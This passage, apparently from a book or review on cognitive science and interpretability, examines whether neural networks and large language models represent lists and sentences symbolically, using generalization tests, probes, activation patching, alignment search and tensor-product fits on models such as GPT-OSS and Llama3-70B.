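
A network that uses the 156 separate codes may fail a test that withholds a letter from one place during training. Phillips's *Are feedforward and recurrent networks systematic?* works through the simplest version of such a test, using ordered pairs of items.

Phillips's feedforward network, which takes in the whole pair at once, had separate units for each item in each position. If Mary never appears second in training, the output unit for "Mary second" learns only to stay off, like the last unit in Marcus's example. Phillips concluded that we can't expect such a network to generalize across positions, except through a lucky choice of starting weights.

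Phillips's recurrent network received the items one at a time through the same units and had to repeat them in order. One of the five items never appeared second in training. After 200 training examples, the network handled that item perfectly in second position. After 50, it was right 76% of the time if the most active output unit counts as its answer, but only 36% of the time if every unit has to be close to its target. Phillips also gave the networks a task in which they had to answer a question about one member of a pair. His overall verdict on both designs was negative.

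A similar test was central to a dispute about human memory. In *Short-Term Memory for Serial Order*, Botvinick and Plaut (2006) presented a recurrent network that reads a list of letters and recalls them in order, making many of the same errors as people. Its code for each letter depends on the letter's position in the list. In *A Fundamental Limitation of the Conjunctive Codes Learned in PDP Models of Cognition*, Bowers, Damian and Davis (2009) replied that the network relied on having been trained on letters in the positions where it had to recall them. When they withheld some letters from some positions in training, the network had trouble recalling them there. They took this as a reason to prefer models in which each letter has a single code that the system binds to a position. Botvinick and Plaut replied the same year, defending context-dependent codes with experimental data on human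 memory and computational work.

The disagreement is hard to resolve because no one knows what practice people have had. An adult has seen every familiar letter in every early position of some word or list, so success in the laboratory doesn't show that a person can succeed without that practice. Phillips had made the general point that researchers can't control what their subjects already know. They can control what a network has been trained on, so the test is more decisive for networks than for people.

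Suppose a network's codes for letters in third place are unrelated to its codes for letters elsewhere, and that training withholds k letters from third place. The network's average accuracy on the withheld letters is then at most 1/k, which is 10% for ten letters. Training hasn't connected the third-place inputs for these letters with any particular answers. Swapping two of these inputs would leave all the training examples unchanged, so a network that starts from random weights responds to them alike on average. Its average chance of giving each answer is therefore the same whichever withheld letter it receives, and its chances of giving the k correct answers add up to at most one.

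A network that does much better must connect a letter's code in third place with its codes elsewhere. If the same connection serves every letter, this comes close to claim 3. Behaviour can therefore rule out fully separate codes, assuming that the starting weights treat the withheld inputs alike and that no earlier training has connected them. One should also withhold many letters, because if only one is withheld, the limit is 100% and the network could succeed by elimination.

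The connection can come from the network's design, though, in which case its presence doesn't show what the task demands. In *Harnessing the Symmetry of Convolutions for Systematic Generalisation*, Mitchell and Bowers (2020) trained networks to distinguish syllable patterns such as "wo fe wo" from those such as "wo fe fe". On syllables absent from training, ordinary recurrent and feedforward networks both scored at chance (50%). A convolutional network, which applied the same weights to every syllable, scored 100%. It couldn't tell syllables apart and could respond only to when each occurred. For "wo fe wo", it could detect that some syllable occurred at the first and third steps but not at the second. Mitchell and Bowers compare this to a rule with variables, "the first item is the same as the third".

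### Lists longer than those in training

Changing the length of a list is a natural way to test whether a network has learned the rule "move item i to place n + 1 − i" for a list of n items, or only something that works for familiar lengths. Mitchell and Bowers ran this test on an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what its memory keeps. The network read a list, then a marker, and had to produce the list in reverse. It trained on 100,000 examples with lists of 7 to 12 letters. Its median score over ten training runs was 100% on new lists of those lengths, but it correctly reversed only 36% of lists of 14, 16 and 18 letters.

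They then rearranged the memory cells into a stack. The network wrote to the bottom cell and could shift the contents up or down, using the same operation at every level. This version scored 100% on both the familiar and the longer lists. They also trained both networks without any lists that contained the letter "a" more than twice. The ordinary LSTM then reversed 76% of such lists, and the stack version reversed all of them.

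The two networks scored identically at the trained lengths and differed only on longer lists. This supports the idea that wider generalization favours a more symbolic mechanism. But Mitchell and Bowers built the stack into their network, so their result doesn't show that an ordinary network would develop one under enough pressure. A perfect score on lists of 18 letters also doesn't guarantee success on lists of 180.

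Transformers can also fail on longer inputs because of how they represent position. If a Transformer learns a separate label for each position and trains on lists of up to six letters, training never changes its label for position seven. The network could have a perfect procedure for positions one to six and still fail on the seventh letter. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, trained several network designs on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. When reversing strings, Transformers and ordinary recurrent networks did only modestly better than guessing, while recurrent networks with an added stack or tape succeeded.

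Griffiths and colleagues report that special ways of encoding positions, and training on a suitable range of artificial languages, have substantially improved neural networks' performance on sequences longer than those they were trained on. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* conjectures that a Transformer tends to handle longer inputs if a short program in the paper's version of RASP does the task at every length. In its experiments, Transformers could copy longer lists when no item occurred twice, but had trouble when items repeated.

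A network could reverse a list without using position numbers, as long as no item repeats. After writing each item, it could find that item in the list and write the one before it. For Q M Z, this gives Z, M, Q, and it would work just as well for a thousand different items. The method fails when items repeat, as in the list Q M Q Z, where the network writes Z and Q and then finds two Qs. If it picks the first, there is nothing before it, and the answer stops too early. Success on longer lists would therefore be weak evidence for codes that count positions, unless the lists also contained repeats.

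Failure on new inputs also doesn't show whether a network uses symbolic representations. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that limited memory may explain some networks' failures on long inputs, as it may explain people's trouble with deeply nested sentences. A network with shared codes for letters and places could fail at 18 letters because its vector can't hold that many accurately.

### Do harder tasks leave fewer solutions?

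So far each test has eliminated some mechanisms and left others. In *Explanatory Models in Neuroscience, Part 2* (2021), the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins propose that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it. They call this the contravariance principle. If so, two systems that succeed at a hard task are more likely to resemble each other internally than two that succeed at an easy one. Cao and Yamins use the principle to explain why networks trained on demanding visual tasks can be good models of the brain.

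Adding a requirement to a task can remove solutions but never add any. Any system that reverses lists of up to twenty letters also reverses lists of up to six, but a system that reverses the shorter lists may fail on the longer ones. Increasing the length to twenty rules out a codebook, which would be too big for any network. It has little effect on separate codes for each letter in each place, whose number increases only from 156 to 520. Those codes fail when letters appear in new places. To rule out a particular rival solution, a task therefore has to be hard in a way that affects that solution.

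The principle also needs a limit on which systems count as possible solutions. Without one, Anderson's construction provides mimics of every system that succeeds, however hard the task. Limiting the number of units excludes the largest mimics, but a very large network can still implement many solutions that a small one can't. And the argument assumes that the systems succeed at the intended task. T5 trained on flipped sets had high accuracy on its training data but no general rule for repetition, so it had done an easier task than the one Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues intended.

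Even if few solutions remain, they may not be symbolic. The network that finds the previous letter by its neighbour would fail on lists with repeats, but one could repair it by having it match the last two or three letters. With enough letters to match, it would handle most random lists of moderate length, still with no code for "third place". Excluding it would require lists with long repeated stretches, and a further repair might handle those too.

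Behaviour has also become weaker evidence that human minds use symbols. Griffiths and colleagues observe that psychologists long treated people's ability to combine familiar parts in new ways as some of the best evidence for symbolic thought. Neural networks now do much the same when judged by the same standards. Griffiths and colleagues also report that people often depart from ideal rules, and that in some experiments networks trained on many related tasks predicted people's varied responses better than purely symbolic models did. They recommend comparing errors, hesitation and uncertainty as well as correct answers, which can reveal more differences between rival mechanisms than a perfect score on list reversal can.

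## How can a claim about internal representations be tested?

Several mechanisms could explain a network's test scores, but researchers can also read and change every activation in an artificial network. Suppose the hypothesis is that a network that reverses lists has a variable for "the third letter". Some part of its internal vector would then have one value after the network reads Q M Z and another after it reads W X C, and the decoder would use this part to write Z or C. Researchers can look for such a part by reading the vector, but they have to change that part to find out whether the decoder uses it.

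### Reading the third letter with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on another network's internal vectors. To look for the third letter, they would run thousands of lists through the encoder, save the vector for each list and label it with that list's third letter. For each of the 26 letters, a linear probe computes a weighted sum of the vector's activations, then picks the letter with the highest sum. Training adjusts only these weights, not those of the reversal network. If the probe then correctly predicts the third letter of new lists, the vectors contain that letter in a form that weighted sums can extract.

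This result is interesting for what it shows about the form in which the vector stores the third letter. We already know that a perfect reversal network's vector contains the letter, because different lists lead to different states. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from vectors that have lost no information. A linear probe is less flexible. It would succeed on new lists if the network used the 156 separate codes, but it would fail if the network used an arbitrary codebook, because the codes for the lists it was trained on would not help it decode the others.

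Hewitt and Liang wanted to know how much of a probe's score comes from the probe itself. Their probes predicted the parts of speech of English words from the vectors of ELMo, a 2018 language model. They also made a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept in every sentence. Because the tags are random, a probe can't use grammar to predict them and has to recognize each word and memorize its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

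| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes score nearly the same on parts of speech, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could have achieved most of its score by memorizing words. Switching off random units during training, the most popular way to constrain probes, did not reliably make them more selective.

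A control task for the third letter would be better if it gave a random label to each of the 676 pairs of first and third letters than if it only renamed the letters. A probe that learns the pair labels almost as well as it learns the third letter memorizes too easily to be informative. If the task only renames the letters, so that every Z counts as an F, any probe that can read the third letter will learn the new names just as easily. Its selectivity would then be zero even if the vectors represented the third letter perfectly.

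Others have criticized how Hewitt and Liang built their controls. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags produce a task unlike real language, in which "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. Other experiments in the same paper nevertheless suggested that this probe was the most selective, and the paper questions whether success on random tags is due entirely to the probe. Vectors that make words easy to tell apart also make their tags easy to memorize, and Hewitt and Liang suspected that this explained a difference between two layers of ELMo.

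Selectivity is still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) includes it in a review of interpretability methods. Researchers now also design controls for particular shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying a state from a model's written reasoning into another run will produce the right answer. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control.

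Even a very selective probe can't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a small network in which a probe finds information that has no causal role. A failed probe also doesn't show that the information is absent, because a linear probe can miss a letter that the network stores in a non-linear form.

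### Changing the third letter

An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, combines two runs of a network. Here the base input is Q M Z and the source input is W X C. Researchers copy the part of the source's vector that supposedly encodes the third letter into the base's vector, then run the decoder on the result. If the hypothesis is right, the network should output C M Q. It would output Z M Q if the copied part had no effect, C X W if it contained the whole list, and C X Q if it contained the second letter as well as the third.

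Geiger, Lu and colleagues explain the method with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, then adds the third. If so, with (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source, copying the intermediate sum from the source run into the base run should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, which neither input gives by itself.

They use such experiments to test for causal abstraction, which is a relation between a network and a simpler program. The program for our hypothesis has variables for the first, second and third letters and outputs them in the opposite order. An alignment matches each variable with a part of the network and translates the states of that part into values of the variable. The program is a causal abstraction of the network under that alignment if, for every input and every intervention:

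```
translate(network's result after the intervention)
    = program's result after the translated intervention
```

In practice, researchers test a sample of interventions and report how often the program and the network agree, a share called the interchange intervention accuracy. Agreement on ordinary inputs shows only that the program and the network give the same answers, while agreement after interventions also shows that their matched parts have the same effects.

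Early versions of this method relied on each variable having its own group of units. They fail for the distributed code in which four units represent the two-letter list AB as 2, 0, 0, 2 and BA as 2, 0, 0, −2. Copying the second letter of BA into AB should give AA, whose code is 2, 0, 2, 0. But the codes for AB and BA differ only in the last unit, so copying any group of units from BA into AB gives either AB or BA.

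The exchange works if we describe the same four activations, a, b, c and d, by their averages and half-differences, because each letter is encoded separately in these combinations of units. The averages (a + b)/2 and (c + d)/2 give the first letter, and the half-differences (a − b)/2 and (c − d)/2 give the second. For AB, the averages are (1, 1) and the half-differences are (1, −1), while for BA they are (1, −1) and (1, 1). Replacing AB's half-differences with BA's gives (1, 1) and (1, 1), and converting back to activations gives 2, 0, 2, 0, the code for AA.

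Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced a way to find such combinations automatically, called distributed alignment search. It looks for a rotation of the internal vector after which each variable has its own coordinates:

1. Choose how many coordinates each variable gets, and start with an arbitrary rotation.
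2. Run a base input and a source input, and rotate both vectors.
3. Copy the chosen coordinates from the source to the base, rotate back, and let the network finish.
4. Compare its output with the program's answer, and adjust the rotation to reduce the error.

The search repeats the last three steps for many pairs of inputs without changing the network's weights. A later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many coordinates to give each variable.

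Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried the search on networks that received four items and had to decide whether the first two matched each other if and only if the last two did. For example, A A B B and A B C D both count as true, but A B C C doesn't. They compared several programs that all solve this task perfectly. In the first layer of a network with 16 units per layer, the program that computes both comparisons separately reached an intervention accuracy of 100%. For the same program, the best alignment with individual units reached only 73%. A program that stores the first item and does everything else in one step stayed near 50%, which is chance. Interventions can therefore distinguish between programs even when they all solve the task perfectly. However, the researchers calculated these figures on the same data they had used to find the rotations.

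They also tested whether the parts they found could be split into simpler codes. In a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, one part appeared to represent whether one word entails another, as "taxi" entails "car". A second rotation split this part almost perfectly into one code for each word, so it held the two words rather than the relation between them. The networks that compared items passed this test, because the part for "the first two match" did not contain a separable code for the first item.

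### What if any mapping is allowed?

These tests depend on how freely researchers may choose the mapping between a network's states and a program's variables. In the reversal network with an arbitrary codebook, for example, Q M Z has the number 4,051. A mapping could look up 4,051, find Q M Z, change the third letter to C, and look up the number for Q M C. The decoder would then output C M Q, as the hypothesis predicts. The intervention accuracy would be 100%, but all the structure would be in the mapping. Researchers could make such a mapping for any network that reverses lists correctly, just as they can label its states with the states of the minimal machine.

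Philosophers found the same problem in the idea that physical systems compute. Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states. Suppose a program goes through the states A, B and A. A rock also changes state over time, and if we label its first and third states "A" and its second "B", the rock has followed the program. In the early 1990s, John Searle suggested that the wall behind him implemented the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of moving molecules in it matched the program's structure. He concluded that computation is something observers assign to a physical system.

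In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), David Chalmers replied that Putnam's mapping describes only what the rock happened to do. To implement a program, a system must also make the right transitions from states it did not enter and for inputs it did not receive. Interchange interventions test this kind of requirement. But Chalmers found the requirement too weak, because a system that contains a clock and a dial with enough settings meets it for every automaton that takes no input. He attributed this to the automata's states having no internal structure, and proposed describing programs by states with several components. Each component must correspond to its own part of the physical system, and the program's rules must hold for every combination of the components' values.

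Chalmers's requirement excludes the codebook, because the number 4,051 has no separate parts for the three letters. But he suggested that the parts might be distinct physical regions, which would also exclude a network that spreads all its letters over the same units. That network meets the requirement if we allow rotated coordinates, but if we allow every possible change of coordinates, the codebook meets it too. Griffiths and colleagues say that deciding when one system implements another will take theoretical and philosophical work as well as better techniques.

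Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, turned the worry about mappings into a theorem. Suppose a network solves a task and a program solves it too. Under fairly mild conditions, some mapping makes the program a causal abstraction of the network, at least for interventions that use values arising from actual inputs. The conditions are that:

- the possible inputs form a finite or countable list;
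- different inputs lead to different states in every layer;
- every output is reachable from every layer;
- the network has enough layers and units to match the program's steps.

The proof relies on states that the network never enters. A layer has a continuum of possible states, but a countable list of inputs reaches only countably many of them. The mapping first gives the states that the inputs reach new coordinates, each of which is enough to identify the input. Each coordinate therefore determines the values of the program's variables. Copying coordinates between two runs usually gives a combination that no input produces. The mapping can assign this combination to any unused state, so the proof picks one from which the network gives the program's answer.

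Sutter and colleagues then trained two kinds of mappings: rotations and non-linear mappings, which were neural networks that can run in reverse. On the task with two comparisons, rotations worked well in the first layer and poorly in the third, but the non-linear mappings worked almost perfectly in every layer. The non-linear mappings even reached over 80% on networks with random, untrained weights.

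The other main experiment used language models from the Pythia family. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The program had one variable, for whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two largest of the four models learned the task, but non-linear mappings reached 100% intervention accuracy on untrained versions of all four. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer mapping matched the model to the program almost perfectly from the start. The accuracy of rotations rose roughly as the model's own performance improved.

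A further test weakens the case against intervention methods. The earlier experiments tested on new sentences, but the names in them had also appeared in training. When Sutter and colleagues tested on different names, the non-linear mapping failed on the untrained version of the largest model, probably because it had memorized facts about particular names. On the trained version, the non-linear mapping was still perfect, and a rotation did reasonably well. The theorem guarantees that a suitable mapping exists, but not that it can be learned from a limited sample or that it will work on new inputs.

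Sutter and colleagues argue that restricting the mapping to rotations may miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, and they cite evidence that some recurrent networks store sequences this way. But removing this restriction may make the result uninformative, and they know of no principled way to balance a mapping's complexity against its accuracy. In the case of list reversal, the hypothesis can determine which mappings to allow. A rotation should be able to separate the places in a tensor product representation if their vectors are at right angles, and a more general linear mapping should be able to if they are only linearly independent. This is a reason to use a linear mapping when testing for tensor products, though if it fails, the network may still have structure of another kind.

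### When an edit works by the wrong route

Even a linear mapping can mislead. In 2023 Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda described an "interpretability illusion", in which an edit has the predicted effect by activating a route that the network doesn't normally use. A toy example needs only three units. Suppose the third letter is either Z or C, and the decoder writes Z if the following sum is 0 and C if it is 1:

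```
output = 0 × u₁ + 2 × u₂ + 1 × u₃
```

The units are (0, 0, 0) for Z and (1, 0, 1) for C. Only u₃ affects the output in normal use. The decoder ignores u₁, even though u₁ also encodes the letter. Changing u₂ would affect the output, but in normal use it is always 0.

If Z is the base and C is the source, exchanging only the part of the vector along the direction (1, 1, 0) gives (½, ½, 0). The output is then 2 × ½ = 1, so the decoder writes C as intended, even though u₃ still has its value for Z. The change in u₁ carries over into u₂ because the direction combines them. A search that rewards only the right output may find this direction instead of u₃.

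To detect the illusion, Makelov and colleagues split a direction into the part that can affect later layers and the part that cannot. Here the part that can affect them is u₂ alone, and exchanging it has no effect because it is 0 in both runs. In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that this criterion would also rule out intuitive and desirable explanations, and that the illusions found in practice resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their searches. Atticus Geiger, who helped to invent distributed alignment search, was an author of both papers.

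List reversal allows a check that doesn't depend on how one defines an illusion. Changing the third letter of Q M Z should give the state for Q M C, so researchers can run the encoder on Q M C and compare its vector with the edited one. In the toy example, the edited vector is (½, ½, 0) and the real vector for C is (1, 0, 1), so the comparison reveals the problem. It would not detect the codebook mapping, which looks up the real state for Q M C, so researchers still need to restrict the mapping as well.

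### What makes a test informative?

Researchers should choose the kind of mapping before they see the results. Choosing a linear mapping isn't enough by itself, because a weighted sum plus a constant can fit any values on a small set of vectors. With 500 units, it can usually fit arbitrary values for 501 lists. There are 17,576 three-letter lists, so researchers can easily fit the mapping to many more lists than the network has units and test it on others.

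They also need a rival hypothesis that predicts something different. In the exchange between Q M Z and W X C, the third letter of each list is also its last, so the result should be C M Q whether the network counts places from the left or from the end. With a longer source list, such as W X C V, copying the network's code for the third letter from the left should give C M Q, but copying its code for the last letter should give V M Q. Researchers can run a separate search for each hypothesis and compare the results on new pairs.

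Researchers can check the test itself on networks with known properties. An untrained network, for example, has not learned to reverse lists, so if a mapping succeeds on it, the answers probably come from the mapping rather than the network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran this control and found that rotations did not improve results on small untrained networks, but helped somewhat when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, because a larger layer contains more random structure that the search can use. Researchers therefore need to compare a trained network with an untrained one of the same size.

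Researchers can also check a test on networks whose mechanism is known because somebody built it in. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes interchange intervention training, which is one way to build in a mechanism. It fixes the alignment and trains the network until exchanges have the same effects in the network as in the program, whereas distributed alignment search fixes the network and looks for the alignment. One could build three kinds of reversal network, one with shared codes, one with 156 separate codes and one with a codebook. A test that can't distinguish these mechanisms in networks built to have them will not distinguish them in an unfamiliar network.

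Finally, the mapping should predict combinations that researchers withheld when they fitted it. Suppose they estimate codes for letters and places from lists in which C never comes third. These lists are enough to predict the vector for Q M C if the network uses shared codes, but not if it uses separate ones. McCoy and colleagues apply this test to sentences by withholding the word "scientist" from the role of subject. The combination only has to be withheld when fitting the mapping, so the test can still show whether the network uses a shared code for C in third place even if C came third thousands of times in the network's own training data.

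### Which of the five claims can each test support?

Claim 1, that a symbolic rule describes the task, needs no test of the network's insides. The other tests support different claims:

| Test | Successful result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | It names the third letter of new lists | Claim 2, for the third letter |
| Interchange intervention with a linear mapping | Q M Z gives C M Q | The output depends on a part for the third letter |
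| Prediction of withheld combinations | Shared codes predict the vector for Q M C | Claim 3 |
| Edit that uses the predicted code | Q M Z gives C M Q | Claims 3 and 4 |

An interchange intervention alone does not establish claim 4, because claim 4 is about parts with the uniform structure described in claim 3. A network with 156 separate codes would also turn Q M Z into C M Q if researchers replaced its code for "Z in third place" with its code for "C in third place".

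None of these tests supports claim 5, which requires a memory and a separate process that reads and writes it. An intervention on the decoder could test part of that claim. Suppose the decoder has written Z and is about to write M. If it has a pointer that is separate from the stored letters, researchers could copy in the pointer's value from one step earlier, and the decoder should write Z again. A decoder that erases each letter after writing it could not write Z again, since Z would be gone. Passing this test would not fully establish claim 5, which also requires discrete symbols, because the decoder might still store its letters as overlapping patterns.

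## Do large language models use symbolic structure?

Large language models learn to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a wide range of text. In doing so, they learn many tasks, including reversing a list. Each layer computes a vector for every token from that token and the ones before it, so a researcher studying how a model encodes a list first has to choose which vectors to examine.

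### Lists and sentences in seven models

McCoy and colleagues examined the vector for the full stop at the end of a list or sentence, because the full stop is the first token whose vector can draw on all the words. They examined five layers in each of seven open models: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b.

McCoy and colleagues fitted the tensor product formula to these vectors and checked whether the fitted vectors could replace the real ones. A language model has no separate decoder for full stops, so they trained one to reconstruct the preceding text from the full stop's vector.

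The texts were lists of three to five nouns, simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", and complex sentences with extra clauses and adjectives. A reconstruction counted as correct only if every word was right. Using the models' real vectors, the decoders reconstructed every simple sentence, and typically more than 85% of the lists and more than half of the complex sentences.

Fitted vectors with the roles "subject", "verb" and "object" also gave perfect results on the simple sentences. For lists, positions counted from both ends did about as well as the real vectors. McCoy and colleagues also tried a scheme in which each word's role is the word before it. Because no list repeated a word, this scheme contained enough information to recover the order. It did substantially worse, even though it had 301 roles to fit and the positional scheme had 12. This is evidence against the idea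 that the models store a list only as a chain of neighbours. Such a chain would be enough to reverse a list without any code for "third place".

Positions also worked better than grammatical roles for the complex sentences, even when McCoy and colleagues trained new decoders to output a grammatical analysis. So at the full stop, these models seem to store a sentence largely as a list of words.

To find out whether the codes are shared, McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula without certain combinations of words and places, then tested it on those combinations. It did far better than guessing in all seven models, except at the first layer in some cases. This result depended on a penalty for using more numbers per code than necessary. In the three models used to set the penalty, accuracy on examples with five new combinations was 0 without it and between 0.86 and 0.90 with it.

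To check that the penalty doesn't create the structure it is meant to detect, McCoy and colleagues tried their method on networks built with a separate random code for every letter in every place. The fit worked on familiar combinations but failed completely on withheld ones, so success on withheld combinations is good evidence that the codes really are related.

### Replacing the vectors inside GPT-OSS

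To test whether a language model itself uses such structure, McCoy and colleagues replaced vectors inside GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, while it worked on six kinds of problem. The experiments took more than 3,000 hours of GPU time, so they used only one model.

Each arithmetic problem, such as 7 + −6 × 3, had one multiplication and one addition. In the syllogisms, GPT-OSS had to choose the conclusion that followed from two premises. The three grammar tasks were making a sentence passive, putting it into the present tense, and turning it into a question.

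The coding task included list reversal. Each problem defined two functions, "change" and "alter", and two lists, x and y. GPT-OSS had to give the result of applying one of the functions to one of the lists. The functions could reverse a list, sort it, repeat it, or add a letter at either end. For example, if "alter" reverses a list and y is S M V, then alter(y) is V M S. To answer, GPT-OSS had to work out which definition went with which name and reverse the list.

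McCoy and colleagues replaced GPT-OSS's vectors with fitted ones in all 25 layers, for every token that the particular problem could affect. They left the fixed instructions and worked examples unchanged. GPT-OSS then generated its answer using the fitted vectors. With its own vectors, it scored 0.76 on syllogisms, 0.94 on passives and above 0.96 on the other tasks. The fitted vectors lowered its average accuracy by at most 2.36 percentage points, with the largest drop in arithmetic.

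In the version that fitted best, each token's vector contained that token and all the earlier ones. Each role combined two positions, so in "The spy helped the poet", for example, the vector for "poet" contained "spy" as "the subject noun, relative to the object noun". Versions that put only one item in each vector did worse.

These results have two limits. McCoy and colleagues counted only correct answers, so the fitted vectors could give a similar score on syllogisms while causing different mistakes. They also wrote the rules that assign roles to tokens, so part of the analysis of each problem is built into the rules. In arithmetic, a number's role includes whether it is negative and which operators have come before it, and the coding task has 3,771 roles. The experiment shows that the formula can describe GPT-OSS's vectors, but not how GPT-OSS produces them.

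### Changing an item or its position

McCoy and colleagues also edited parts of GPT-OSS's own vectors. They subtracted the fitted code for an item in one role and added the code for a different item or role. For example, they replaced the code for 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 with the code for 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time.

One edit changed the position of "polite" in the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", moving it from the object to the subject. If the edit worked, GPT-OSS would respond as if the sentence had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". In the tense-changing task, such edits to adjectives worked 98% of the time.

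| Edit | Success |
|---|---|
| Replace a number in an arithmetic problem | 0.978 |
| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic problem | 0.978 |
| Replace a letter in a list in the code | 0.99 |
| Move a letter from one list to the other | 0.950 |
| Change which function the code calls | 0.95 |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | 0.980 |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 0.892 |

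The average over all 31 kinds of edit, with 100 examples of each, was 0.903. Replacing an item worked almost as well when McCoy and colleagues edited only that item's vector. Moving an item worked much worse unless they also edited the vectors of other tokens. GPT-OSS therefore seems to store an item's identity mostly in that item's vector, and to spread information about the structure over the vectors of many tokens.

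An edit to "polite" might change only its place in the word order. McCoy and colleagues tested this with pairs of sentences. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", moving "popular" to "librarian" takes it from fifth word to eighth. In "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", the same move also takes it from fifth to eighth, but between different grammatical positions. If only word order mattered, an edit designed for one sentence would work equally well on the other. Across eight such comparisons, edits worked at least 94% of the time on the sentences they were designed for and between 0% and 61% on the others. The success rates on the others were highest for sentences with relative clauses, so word order may still have played some part there.

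For the grammar tasks, syllogisms and code, these edits and the tests on withheld combinations together support claims 3 and 4.

### Variables in a three-item pattern

The edits show that GPT-OSS depends on certain information, but not which parts of the model process it. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for such parts in Llama3-70B, a language model from Meta. They gave it two examples of a pattern, either ABA or ABB, followed by an incomplete third example. After Q M Q, Z B Z and K T, for instance, the correct next item is K. The items were random tokens, and Llama3-70B was right 95% of the time.

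They proposed that three kinds of attention head do the work:

1. In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the third item of an example with the first two. They pass on the position of the matching item without its identity, so Q M Q and Z B Z give the same result.
2. In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads use the examples to predict whether the next item should be an A or a B.
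3. In the later layers, retrieval heads find the item with that role in the incomplete example and copy it.

A simplified version of their main test uses one example instead of two. The base prompt is Q M Q followed by K T, and the source prompt is M Q Q followed by T K. The correct answer to both is K, and the third item of the example is Q in both, but that Q matches the first item in the base prompt and the second item in the source prompt. If the early heads encode only which earlier item the third one matches, copying their output at the third item from the source to the base should make the model continue K T with T, which is not the correct answer to either prompt.

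Yang and colleagues measured how far such exchanges shifted the model's preference towards the predicted answer. The effects appeared in the expected layers and positions, and a fairly small number of heads produced them. These heads mostly attended to the positions the proposal predicts.

Retrieval heads come closer to claim 5 than anything in McCoy and colleagues' results. Yang and colleagues compare them to a program that follows a pointer to stored data. The heads read from the prompt, which serves as the memory, as it does in Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues' account of copying and reversal. But the pointer is a distributed vector, so the heads don't pass each other discrete symbols.

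The early heads may also do something simpler than their name suggests, by labeling the whole pattern without a reusable code for the variable A. With only two patterns, identifying the third item as an A is the same as identifying the pattern as ABA. A test with many patterns could distinguish the two possibilities by checking whether A has the same code in each pattern.

### Success without the mechanism

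Yang and colleagues consider reliable success on this task "already strongly suggestive" of some form of symbol processing, because the random tokens rule out learned associations between particular items. This is a version of the argument from task demands. Li and Webb (2026) provide a counterexample in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* Taylor Webb also worked on the earlier paper.

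They trained Transformers from scratch on a similar task, with one complete example before the incomplete one. To test for a symbolic mechanism, they averaged the vectors for the third item over many ABA prompts and over many ABB prompts. They then edited that item's vector in a new ABA prompt:

```
new vector = old vector − average for ABA + average for ABB
```

The flip rate is the share of prompts for which this edit, or the reverse edit on an ABB prompt, makes the network give the answer that the other pattern requires. When the networks first reached 95% accuracy, the flip rate depended heavily on the training data:

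| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 50 different tokens, 2 patterns | 0% |
| 100 different tokens, 2 patterns | 5% |
| 100 different tokens, 10 patterns | 95% |
| 500 or more different tokens, 2 patterns | close to 100% |

The networks trained on 100 tokens and two patterns solved new problems, but the edit almost never worked on them. When Li and Webb continued training well past this point, the flip rate rose sharply. They conclude that these networks first learn a solution that generalizes without symbols and later develop a symbolic one.

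However, a low flip rate is weaker evidence than a high one. The edit works only if the network encodes the pattern at the third item and adding an average difference can change it. A network that encodes the pattern elsewhere, or in a non-linear form, would also have a low flip rate. The experiment does show that success on new problems doesn't guarantee the mechanism that Li and Webb were looking for.

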